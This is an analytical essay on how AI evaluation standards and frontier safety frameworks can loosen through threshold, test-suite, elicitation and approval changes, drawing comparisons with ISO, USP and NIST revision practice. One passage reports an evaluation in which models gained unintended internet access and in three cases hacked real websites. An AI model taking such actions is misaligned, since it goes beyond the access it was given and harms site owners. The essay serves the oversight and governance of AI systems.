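# Amending AI evaluation standards without letting acceptance criteria drift

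## What an evaluation standard fixes, and what counts as drift

An AI evaluation standard is a written rule that fixes which tests to run on an AI model, how to run them, what result counts as acceptable and what the developer must then do. Companies that build the most capable models use these standards to decide whether to release a model and what protections to add, such as limits on who may use it or software that monitors for misuse.

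Within a year or two, every new model may score near the top of a test that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones, and someone then has to rewrite the test. Each revision can make the standard easier to satisfy, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities triggers safeguards. If a developer replaces the old questions with harder ones but keeps the same trigger score, scores fall and fewer models trigger the safeguards.

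### Frontier safety frameworks

The best-known AI evaluation standards are frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer links levels of capability to safeguards. Anthropic adopted an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies with such frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

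Many of these frameworks have an if-then form. Anthropic (2026) described its original policy as a rule that if a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The form is attractive because the developer writes the rule before anyone knows which model will trigger it or how much money will depend on the answer.

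On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level and had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, as reported in its *Path to Astra* (2026).

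### The parts of a standard

The label "Critical" depends on a harm, a threshold, a test suite, a way of drawing out the model's abilities, a scoring rule and a required response. Changing any of them can change what the standard accepts.

An evaluation standard starts from the harm it addresses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each area of risk, the company keeps a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to such harm. A threat model that covers only lone amateurs requires different tests from one that includes well-funded teams, so changing the threat model affects the rest of the standard.

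The threshold is the level of capability at which a different response becomes necessary, and developers usually state it in words. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Whether a model meets this definition depends partly on how an assessor reads "hardened". OpenAI based its finding partly on expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if the targets differed. But an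 assessor who read "hardened" as "fully hardened" would have raised the threshold without changing its wording.

A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. If the company had written "relative to the tools available today", the threshold would have become slightly harder to reach with every capable AI product released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a footnote defines as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

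Since nobody can measure "Critical" directly, developers rely on a test suite, a set of tasks with scoring rules. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to these older flaws might have affected the results, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI did not base its decision on a single cut-off, but if it had set one at 50%, both models would have exceeded it on the old suite and neither would have on the new one.

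A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, but it treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better technique. Elicitation is probably the easiest part of a standard to weaken unnoticed. METR found commitments on it in only seven of the twelve policies, and a developer whose policy has none can put less effort into elicitation without amending the policy.

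The scoring method can change a result just as much. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If the pass mark were 60%, the number of attempts allowed would alone determine whether Sol passed.

The last thing a standard fixes is the required response. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The company may adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*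 (2026) gives the company's assessors more discretion. When they judge whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, they may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well those models are protected. A level of risk that Google would have refused one year could therefore become acceptable the next because competitors had released weakly protected models, even if the framework had not been revised.

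Turning a score into a verdict also takes human judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence before recommending a finding, and leadership makes the final decision. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may be nearing a critical level, and it may update one after a model has reached it if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic is being honest about the state of the science, but its approach leaves outsiders less fixed text to check for changes.

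### Drift, staleness and amendment

Drift is a change in what a standard accepts that nobody openly decided on and justified. It can happen in one step or in many. For example, a developer might raise a trigger score from 50 to 52 because two points lie within measurement error, then do the same at each of the next four revisions. The trigger is now 60, though nobody decided that 60 was safe. Drift can also tighten a standard, as when new tasks turn out to be easier than the old ones, but commercial pressure is mostly toward loosening it.

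Staleness is the opposite failure, in which the text stays the same while the risk changes. Anthropic gave an example in February 2026. Its models could pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that a model's risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Part of the problem is saturation, which occurs when systems score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them.

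An amendment is legitimate when someone with the authority to make it decides on it openly and states the reasons. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, it recorded the removal in a change log and explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. This was not drift, because even someone who thinks the decision was wrong can find it and argue with the reason. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change was made, so a legitimate amendment may loosen a standard a great deal.

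Developers cannot realistically avoid drift by never amending their standards. A stable standard lets people compare this year's model with last year's. It also gives a commitment force, because a developer that can rewrite the trigger whenever a model comes near it has not promised much. But a standard that nobody revises keeps producing reassuring results after the risk has changed. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and developers use these provisions often. The change log of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

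Older fields have long faced this tension. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes voluntary standards for industry, and its members review each one at least every five years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the country's measurement standards and writes technical standards, including the encryption standards that federal agencies follow. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a private nonprofit, publishes quality standards for medicines that give each test a procedure and an acceptance criterion, the condition a result must meet.

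The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies reference standards for vaccines and other biological products. These are physical materials with an assigned value, against which laboratories measure their own samples. When a stock runs out, the WHO must assign a value to its replacement so that the unit of potency stays the same. Equating, the statistical conversion of scores on one test to the scale of another, similarly keeps scores comparable across versions of an exam and could do so for AI test suites.

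### A test of 100 tasks

A hypothetical developer worries that its models could help unskilled attackers break into company networks. It writes a suite of 100 cyber tasks, gives each model ten attempts at every task with the best tools available, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves at least 50 tasks, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release. Model A solves 46, so the developer clears it for release with ordinary safeguards.

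That margin is small. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the developer might have written, the standard error of Model A's score is the square root of 100 × 0.46 × 0.54, or about five tasks. A different sample of tasks could easily have put the model over the threshold, and so could slightly better tools.

Now suppose that a successor, Model B, would solve 55 tasks under these rules. The developer revises the standard before testing it. The criterion could loosen in four ways, each of which would spare Model B the stronger safeguards before release:

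1. An easier threshold. The developer raises the trigger from 50 tasks to 60. Model B's 55 no longer reaches it, and anyone who compares the two versions can see why.
2. Harder tasks with the same cut-off. The developer removes 30 tasks that every recent model solves and writes 30 difficult ones in their place. Model B had solved all 30 of the old tasks and solves five of the new, so its score drops from 55 to 30. The reason for the replacement was sound, and the trigger is still 50.
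3. Weaker elicitation. To save computing costs, the developer allows one attempt per task where it used to allow ten. Model B solves 41. If the written standard never mentioned the number of attempts, there is no edit for a reader to find.
4. A weaker response. Model B takes the original test, scores 55 and crosses the line. But where the old text called for stronger safeguards before release, the new text calls for a review of safeguards within 90 days after it.

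A revision can also look like a loosening or a tightening when it is neither. A model that solved exactly 50 of the original tasks, including the 30 easy ones, would score 25 on the new suite if it solved five of the 30 harder replacements. A developer that brought in the harder tasks and cut the trigger from 50 to 25 would have halved the most visible number in the standard but left the criterion about as strict as before.

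## Deciding when to reopen a standard

The timing of a revision can favour one outcome. A developer that reopens its standard only when a model is about to fail will mostly loosen the standard. Standards bodies and AI developers have timed revisions in three ways: on fixed dates, continuously, or after a triggering event.

### Fixed dates

ISO has long scheduled a systematic review of each standard every five years, in which national members vote to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The review takes place even if nobody has complained, which matters because an outdated standard may do no visible harm for years.

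ISO (2026) told its committees that it would replace this system with "stability dates" from May 2027. Reviews already under way will continue, but ISO will start no new ones after 5 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association. That apparently leaves almost seven months in which neither system prompts a new review, though committees can still start a revision whenever they think one is necessary.

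ISO/IEC (2026) define a stability date as the year until which users can expect a document to stay unchanged. The committee chooses the date based on how settled the subject is, up to five years ahead for a first edition and up to 12 years after each confirmation. At the start of each year, national members learn which documents are due for review and gather comments. The committee must then decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each one.

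Varying the interval by subject is more sensible than giving every subject the same one, but the limits are far too long for AI. A revision project has up to 36 months to reach approval, so a committee that waited for a five-year date could leave its text unchanged for eight years, when frontier safety frameworks have existed for little more than three.

NIST's review schedule is looser. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), its voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, says NIST will review the content "regularly". AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that NIST plans a formal community review before 2028. But NIST is already revising the framework, at least partly for political reasons. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A firm review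 date would not have stopped that order, but if NIST had listed in advance what evidence would make it reopen the framework, readers could check the revision against the list.

### Continuous revision and the heavy-metals test

USP can open any chapter of its standards whenever its experts see a need. It publishes proposals in its journal, *Pharmacopeial Forum*, and announces some changes through notices called Revision Bulletins. But completing a change can take years. USP retired its old heavy-metals test more than five years after the first official date of the new standards.

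In that test, described in general chapter 231, an analyst treated a sample so that any heavy metals formed dark sulfides, then compared its colour by eye with that of a solution containing a known amount of lead. The sample passed if it was no darker. Q Laboratories, a testing company, describes the method as a century old. Because the test produced one overall colour, the analyst could not tell which metals were present or how much there was of each. Some versions also required burning the sample first, which could drive off mercury before the comparison.

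The test's most serious weakness was that dangerous samples could pass. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that USP said the test was "no longer sufficiently sensitive" to detect several impurities at levels known to be toxic. According to Thermo Fisher's *USP 232 & ICH Q3D elemental impurities in drugs*, USP's experts wanted the revision to take account of modern instruments and current health information. No single incident prompted it.

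USP split the replacement into chapter 232, which sets limits for individual elements, and chapter 233, which describes how to measure them. The new methods heat a sample into a plasma and identify each element by the light it emits or the mass of its atoms, often down to parts per billion. Because the limits are in a separate chapter, USP can later improve a measurement method without reconsidering how much lead is safe.

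The industry had discussed revising chapter 231 for about a decade by the time USP set 1 December 2012 as the official date for the new chapters. An appeal delayed that date to 1 February 2013, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported. USP's general rules did not require manufacturers to use the new chapters until 1 December 2015, according to the trade notice *Elemental Impurities*. In January 2015, USP moved that deadline to 1 January 2018 and also postponed the removal of chapter 231.

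The last delay was meant to bring USP into line with the International Conference on Harmonization (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. The ICH had issued its own guideline on elemental impurities in December 2014 and given existing products 36 months to comply (BioPharm International). In the meantime, manufacturers could use either the old approach or the new one (*USP Establishes Elemental Impurities Implementation Dates*, Pharmaceutical Technology). The new chapters took effect on 1 January 2018 (Mulero, 2018, *FDA Finalizes ICH Guidance on Elemental Impurities*).

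USP had good reasons to wait. Different deadlines in different markets would have made the change harder for manufacturers, and USP's own books contained more than 1,200 references to chapter 231, according to *USP Chapters <232> and <233> Implementation Strategy* (Zaidi, 2024). But throughout the delay, manufacturers could rely on a test that USP had said missed toxic levels of some metals. USP had decided to reopen the standard long before, but it had no rule for how much a pass on the old test should count until the new one became compulsory.

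### Triggering events

A developer can also specify in advance which events will reopen its standard. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. Incidents can also lead a developer to reopen its standard without such a commitment. OpenAI, for example, began rewriting its framework after the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

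Triggers can keep pace with the risk only if someone notices the triggering event. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Triggering events also tend to occur when a release decision is pending. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but argues that they should need much stronger grounds when responding to a pending event.

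Anthropic now combines scheduled reports with updates triggered by events. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and its May 2026 policy revision refined the rules for updates between reports. The schedule requires a review even when nothing seems wrong, and the extra updates address unexpected developments.

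### Signs that a test is stale

Saturation is the easiest sign to measure that a standard may need reopening. If two models solve 94 and 97 of 100 tasks, and their results are treated as independent, the gap is about one standard error, so the test barely separates them. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites a 2022 study in *Nature Communications* of 3,765 benchmarks, a large fraction of which quickly approached saturation. It also cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that publicly described tests of biological risk are "essentially entirely saturated".

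A test most needs to distinguish models that fall just above its trigger from those just below. In the hypothetical suite of 100 cyber tasks with a trigger of 50, it does little harm if every model solves the same 30 tasks, because a new model could still score on either side of 50. But once every new model solves 80, the suite can't help the developer decide anything about the next one, even though no model is close to 100.

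A test can saturate even if it has no maximum score. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in its automated research suite. On one task, which measured how much a model could speed up a piece of code, Mythos Preview reached a factor of 399. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 190 and the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252, so a higher speed-up did not reliably indicate a newer model. The scores still differed, but comparison with human experts could no longer show that a model was below the level of concern.

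Leaked answers are harder to detect. Testers can compare a model's score on old tasks with its score on fresh ones, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws. A lower score on the fresh tasks could mean that answers to the old ones leaked, or just that the fresh tasks are harder. To tell which, testers can give both sets to people or older models that could not have seen the answers. Suppose the new model falls from 80 to 50 and the unexposed group falls from 60 to 50. Difficulty then explains roughly 10 points of the new model's fall, and exposure may explain the other 20. This method is unreliable near 0 or 100, where scores have little room to move.

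Some tasks are faulty, with wrong answers in the scoring key or instructions that nobody could follow. OpenAI found both leaked answers and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. To find them, testers can ask experts to re-solve a random sample, and can inspect tasks that weak models pass and strong ones fail. The sample has to be large, because if experts find four faulty tasks among 50 from a big suite, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

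It also matters whether an error raises or lowers scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers raise scores and may trigger unnecessary safeguards. Unsolvable tasks lower scores, which may leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Although leaks are more embarrassing, developers should probably worry more about unsolvable tasks.

Statistics can't show that the threat has changed, so someone has to compare the threat model with recent incidents and expert advice, list the known routes to harm, and count how many have at least one test. A developer should do this even when its scores look good, because a suite that has no test for one of these routes can still distinguish very well between models.

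### Too often or too late

Anthropic's first policy called for model evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This schedule was for testing models, not for rewriting the standard, but the trade-off between frequency and quality is similar.

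Anthropic's reason for lengthening the interval between tests has some support. It admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and a rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is. But three days are weak grounds for adding three months. A short extension with a published explanation would have solved the problem. The longer interval doubled the time in which new abilities could develop between tests. The change loosened the schedule, but it was not drift, because Anthropic explained it openly.

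Frequent changes to the text also have drawbacks. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 13 weeks from 24 February to 26 May 2026. At least one was justified, because readers had noticed that the threshold for automated AI research could mean two things. But outsiders have to check the whole policy again after each new version, and each revision is another opportunity to loosen it.

Anthropic's recent risk reports show the drawback of waiting. By February 2026, the company's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if all 16 had given the same answer, a random sample of that size could not rule out that one in six of their colleagues disagreed. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed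 with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also recommended a larger survey and earlier indicators of progress.

The problem persisted in August. Anthropic said in its new risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured improvements, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that its models had not reached the threshold for extra safeguards, but it was less confident than before.

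Anthropic had a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic associates a score of roughly 85% with a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably, which leaves room for scores to rise but also makes the gap to 85% depend on which tasks it removed.

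A simple model helps to weigh the burden of revising a standard against the harm of letting it go stale. Suppose each revision imposes a burden C, and the monthly harm from staleness, measured in the same units, starts at zero and grows by s every month until the next revision. With T months between revisions, the average monthly total is C/T + sT/2, which is lowest when T is the square root of 2C/s. If tests go stale four times as fast, the developer should revise them twice as often. In reality the harm may jump when a dangerous model passes a stale test, which is a reason to revise sooner.

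Some parts of a standard also become outdated faster than others. A test suite may be useful for only a few months, while the amount of harm a developer should prevent changes slowly, if at all. It therefore makes sense to reopen tests more readily than thresholds, as USP can do because it keeps limits and methods in separate chapters.

### A rule for reopening

A developer could adopt the following rule:

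1. Every six months, review the whole standard and publish a decision to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw each part.
2. Between reviews, reopen the test suite within 30 days if it can no longer separate models near the trigger, or if leaked answers or faulty tasks could have changed a verdict.
3. Reopen a threshold between reviews only if an incident or new research reveals a route to harm that the threat model missed. A model's approach to the threshold is not a reason.
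4. Until a replacement is in force, count a stale test's result against a model but never in its favour.

The six months and 30 days are judgement calls, and a developer should settle them before it knows the next model's scores. The fourth part deals with the gap that USP left. Under it, a sample would have had to pass both the old colour test and a modern measurement.

Anthropic already takes a similar approach to chemical and biological weapons. Benzinga reported that the company now acts as though its models can significantly help people trying to make such weapons. This approach may impose safeguards that a model does not need, but the burden of those safeguards gives the developer a reason to finish the new test.

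## Classing a change and choosing who approves it

When a developer amends its standard, someone has to decide how much scrutiny each change needs. The board should probably meet to approve a higher threshold, but not to approve a spelling correction. Many changes fall between the two, and the people who want a change have a reason to call it small, because small changes usually face fewer checks.

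### How established bodies sort changes

ISO has three main categories of change to a standard. A correction, long known as a technical corrigendum, fixes an error or ambiguity that was introduced during drafting or printing and could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. ISO does not use corrections to update outdated information. An amendment alters or adds to technical requirements that members have already agreed on. A new edition replaces the whole text.

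The category of a change determines how it is approved. ISO's central office can publish a correction after consulting the committee's secretariat, without a ballot of national members. An amendment goes through much the same stages as a new standard, including a 12-week ballot on the draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO also limits each edition to two separate corrections or amendments. A third requires a new edition, so that readers don't have to piece together the current rules from many small documents.

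USP sorts changes by urgency as well as by weight. For an ordinary revision, it publishes the proposal in *Pharmacopeial Forum* and takes comments for 90 days. An expert committee then votes, and the new text usually takes effect about six months after publication. An Interim Revision Announcement has the same 90-day comment period but takes effect sooner, because USP posts it online without waiting for the next regular publication. When a change cannot wait, USP issues a Revision Bulletin, generally with no comment period. Errata also have no comment period, but they only correct text that does not match what USP's experts approved.

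NIST uses version numbers to show how significant a change is. Its AI Risk Management Framework has a two-part version number. The first part changes with a major revision and the second with a minor one, and a table records every change. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, now uses three parts. In August 2025, after about two weeks of public comment, NIST issued version 5.2.0, a minor release that added requirements on the security of software updates. Version 5.1.1, issued in November 2023, was what NIST called a patch release, but it added a new control on the systems that verify users' identities and permissions. An organisation that met every control in version 5.1 could therefore have failed to meet version 5.1.1.

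Version numbers are an even less reliable guide to the size of AI developers' changes. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google introduced a new tier of capability levels, merged two areas of risk and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. Anthropic's version 3.1, published two weeks earlier, mainly reworded one threshold.

### Dated and undated references

A standard can also change when a document it cites changes. If an ISO document cites another document with its year, only that edition applies. An undated reference is to the latest edition, including any amendments. ISO's drafting rules allow an undated reference only to a whole document, and only if the committee can accept all future changes to it. A reference to a particular clause or table needs a date, since the next edition may renumber or rewrite it.

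Suppose the hypothetical developer's standard required it to use an outside group's suite of cyber tasks, without naming an edition. If the group replaced the easy tasks with harder ones, Model B would again fall below the trigger, even though the standard's text would be unchanged and nobody at the developer would have had to approve anything. Naming a specific edition would have prevented this, but the developer would then have to notice when that edition became outdated.

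Frontier safety frameworks contain both dated and undated references, though developers don't use ISO's terms for them. OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021 is effectively dated. So is Anthropic's promise to keep filters at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", the software it first used to block help with dangerous weapons. OpenAI also writes that its security practices align with frameworks such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, without giving an edition for either. When NIST added requirements in August 2025, four months after OpenAI published its text, the meaning of that text arguably changed, although "align with" is loose enough that the practical effect may have been small.

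Undated references are sometimes appropriate. OpenAI tests models with the "best presently-available" supporting software, so its tests should become more demanding as tools improve, which is desirable because attackers will have the better tools too. Google lets its assessors consider the protections on rival models, which is more worrying because rivals can weaken those protections. As a rule of thumb, a developer should leave a reference undated only if later changes are likely to make the standard stricter, and should date its references to baselines and test suites.

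### Who approves changes at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for approving changes to their frameworks, but neither sorts changes as finely as ISO or USP. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

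| Document | Who proposes changes | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust is consulted |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Not stated | Chief executive or the chief executive's delegate | Safety Advisory Group recommends; Board may reverse the decision |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Any of seven named officers or groups | Not stated; the legal department oversees the process | A board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee "material" updates |
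| Frontier Safety Framework (Google) | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |

Anthropic's rule is the strongest of these as written. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, so it matters that those changes need the Board's approval. Even a change labeled a clarification needs that approval, because the rule makes no exception for small changes.

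The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, has a weaker role than the Board. Both must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by comparing its risks with those of rival models. The Trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers. But it is only consulted on changes to the policy that gives it these powers, so the Board could remove the powers even if the Trust objected.

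The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a disputed phrase can take on a settled meaning without going to the Board. Some interpretation is unavoidable, since no policy can anticipate every case. But if the officer reads a phrase the same way several times, that reading has become part of the standard, and the Board should see it.

At OpenAI, one person can decide both to release a model and to change the rule that governs its release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the committee's participation. The Board can reverse a decision but does not need to approve it first, so a change stands unless directors notice it and act.

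OpenAI's newer governance framework involves directors more directly, but only for material updates. The rule on updates does not define "material", and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Lawyers will probably judge well whether a change affects legal compliance, but they may be less able to tell whether a different scoring rule would let a dangerous model pass.

Google's rule gives outsiders the least to check. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It says it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk, but it does not publish who they are, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a looser threshold are also responsible for launching the model.

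### Changes outside the versioned text

An approval rule for edits to a policy's text does not cover changes in practice that leave the text as it was. In 2024, Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, which it described as doing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic replaced these tasks during a round of evaluations without updating the policy. It disclosed this in October 2024 and acknowledged that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It said it believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability.

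The people running Anthropic's evaluations had in effect changed part of the standard, and readers learned of it only afterwards. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the old and new tasks when it disclosed the change, so readers had to take its word that the new ones were stronger. It may well have been right about the new tasks, since placeholders are meant to be temporary, and it deserves credit for disclosing a departure that outsiders might never have found.

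Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, resolved the ambiguity by removing the requirement. Anthropic would now make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on prespecified evaluations. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that the new approach was more practical than having the Board approve evaluations in advance. Version 2.0 also dropped specific numbers for elicitation effort and for the safety margin between tests.

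The argument about practicality is partly convincing. A board that meets a few times a year cannot approve every new task, and waiting for it could leave a developer using an outdated test. But Anthropic solved this problem by removing the Board's approval of tests altogether. The Board could instead have approved the conditions that any replacement test had to meet. Anthropic could now replace its autonomy tasks without amending anything, even if the new tasks were much harder for a model to pass.

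OpenAI and Google also keep important numbers outside their versioned texts. OpenAI's framework does not list the "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests or assign anyone to approve changes to them. If a model scores below these thresholds, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that the model lacks dangerous capabilities and recommend no further action. Raising a threshold could therefore prevent an investigation. Google can raise an alert threshold through a response plan for a particular model, without issuing a new version of its framework.

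The required response can also be defined outside a standard's text. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not require OpenAI to put that specification in the framework. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it described the required safeguards in a blog post that still linked to the framework's April 2025 update.

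Some changes made this way are improvements. Constantin reported that in August 2026, while rewriting its framework, OpenAI began requiring a new monitoring system for a major stage of training on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required. This tightened OpenAI's safeguards, but until the requirement is in the framework, the company could withdraw it without an amendment, and the added expense gives it a reason to do so.

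Anthropic keeps a better record of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document that lists goals for improving safeguards and can be changed without revising the main policy. When the company completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old version to a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outside researchers. The archive preserves the goal's original wording and target date of January 2027, and records that Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Readers can therefore check the result against the original promise. Developers could keep the same kind of archive for test suites and trigger scores, withholding details that would help attackers or leak answers.

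### When a clarification changes the standard

Developers often describe their changes as clarifications. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is a good case for checking whether that description is accurate. Anthropic said on its website that it had made two minor updates and that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. The policy's changelog lists both and a third, about how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. There, Anthropic calls the changes "mostly clarificatory" but adds that the revision of the threshold for automated AI research "involves some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent.

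The old wording of that threshold, in version 3.0, could have meant either that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. Suppose AI tools double its researchers' productivity, but progress becomes only 50% faster because the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold on the second reading of version 3.0, but not under version 3.1. The edit was therefore substantive, and it ruled out the reading under which Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold sooner.

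Anthropic could reply that it had always meant the pace of progress, so nothing had changed. ISO might accept this as a correction, since it allows corrections to ambiguities that a committee introduced by accident. But ISO can compare the published text with the drafts its members voted on, and USP can compare an erratum with what its experts approved. Readers of Anthropic's policy have no public record of what the Board thought it was approving, only a text that supported both readings.

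Another edit in version 3.1 only clarified the policy. Anthropic added that it might pause development even where the policy did not require it to. Because Anthropic had always been free to do this, the new sentence does not change the outcome of any case. A single version can contain both kinds of change, so a developer should class each edit separately.

The labels on earlier revisions also made some changes easy to overlook. Under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", the changelog for version 2.0 records that Anthropic removed a commitment to protect models with its basic safeguards against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. In version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, it amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A security plan that did not address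 a skilled employee acting alone would have failed the old standard but could meet the new one. Anthropic gave its reasons for both changes, so neither was drift.

A change labelled a clarification can also tighten the standard. OpenAI's 2025 change log includes an item that begins "Clarify approach to establishing safeguard efficacy". In it, OpenAI said it was abandoning a "flawed approach", in which it repeated its capability tests on a model with safeguards in place, and would now assess each safeguard more thoroughly. A model that refused every test question could have looked safe under the old method, even if an attacker could easily get around its refusals.

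### A working rule

A change is substantive if any plausible case would be decided differently under the new text. The rule depends on outcomes, so nobody has to work out what the drafters intended. If the old text had several reasonable readings, the developer should compare the new text with each of them.

To apply the rule, the developer needs a list of cases. The developer can start with every model it has already tested, then add hypothetical models that fall just above and just below each threshold. Someone who did not draft the change should decide each case under both the old text and the new one. If the decision differs in any case, the change is substantive.

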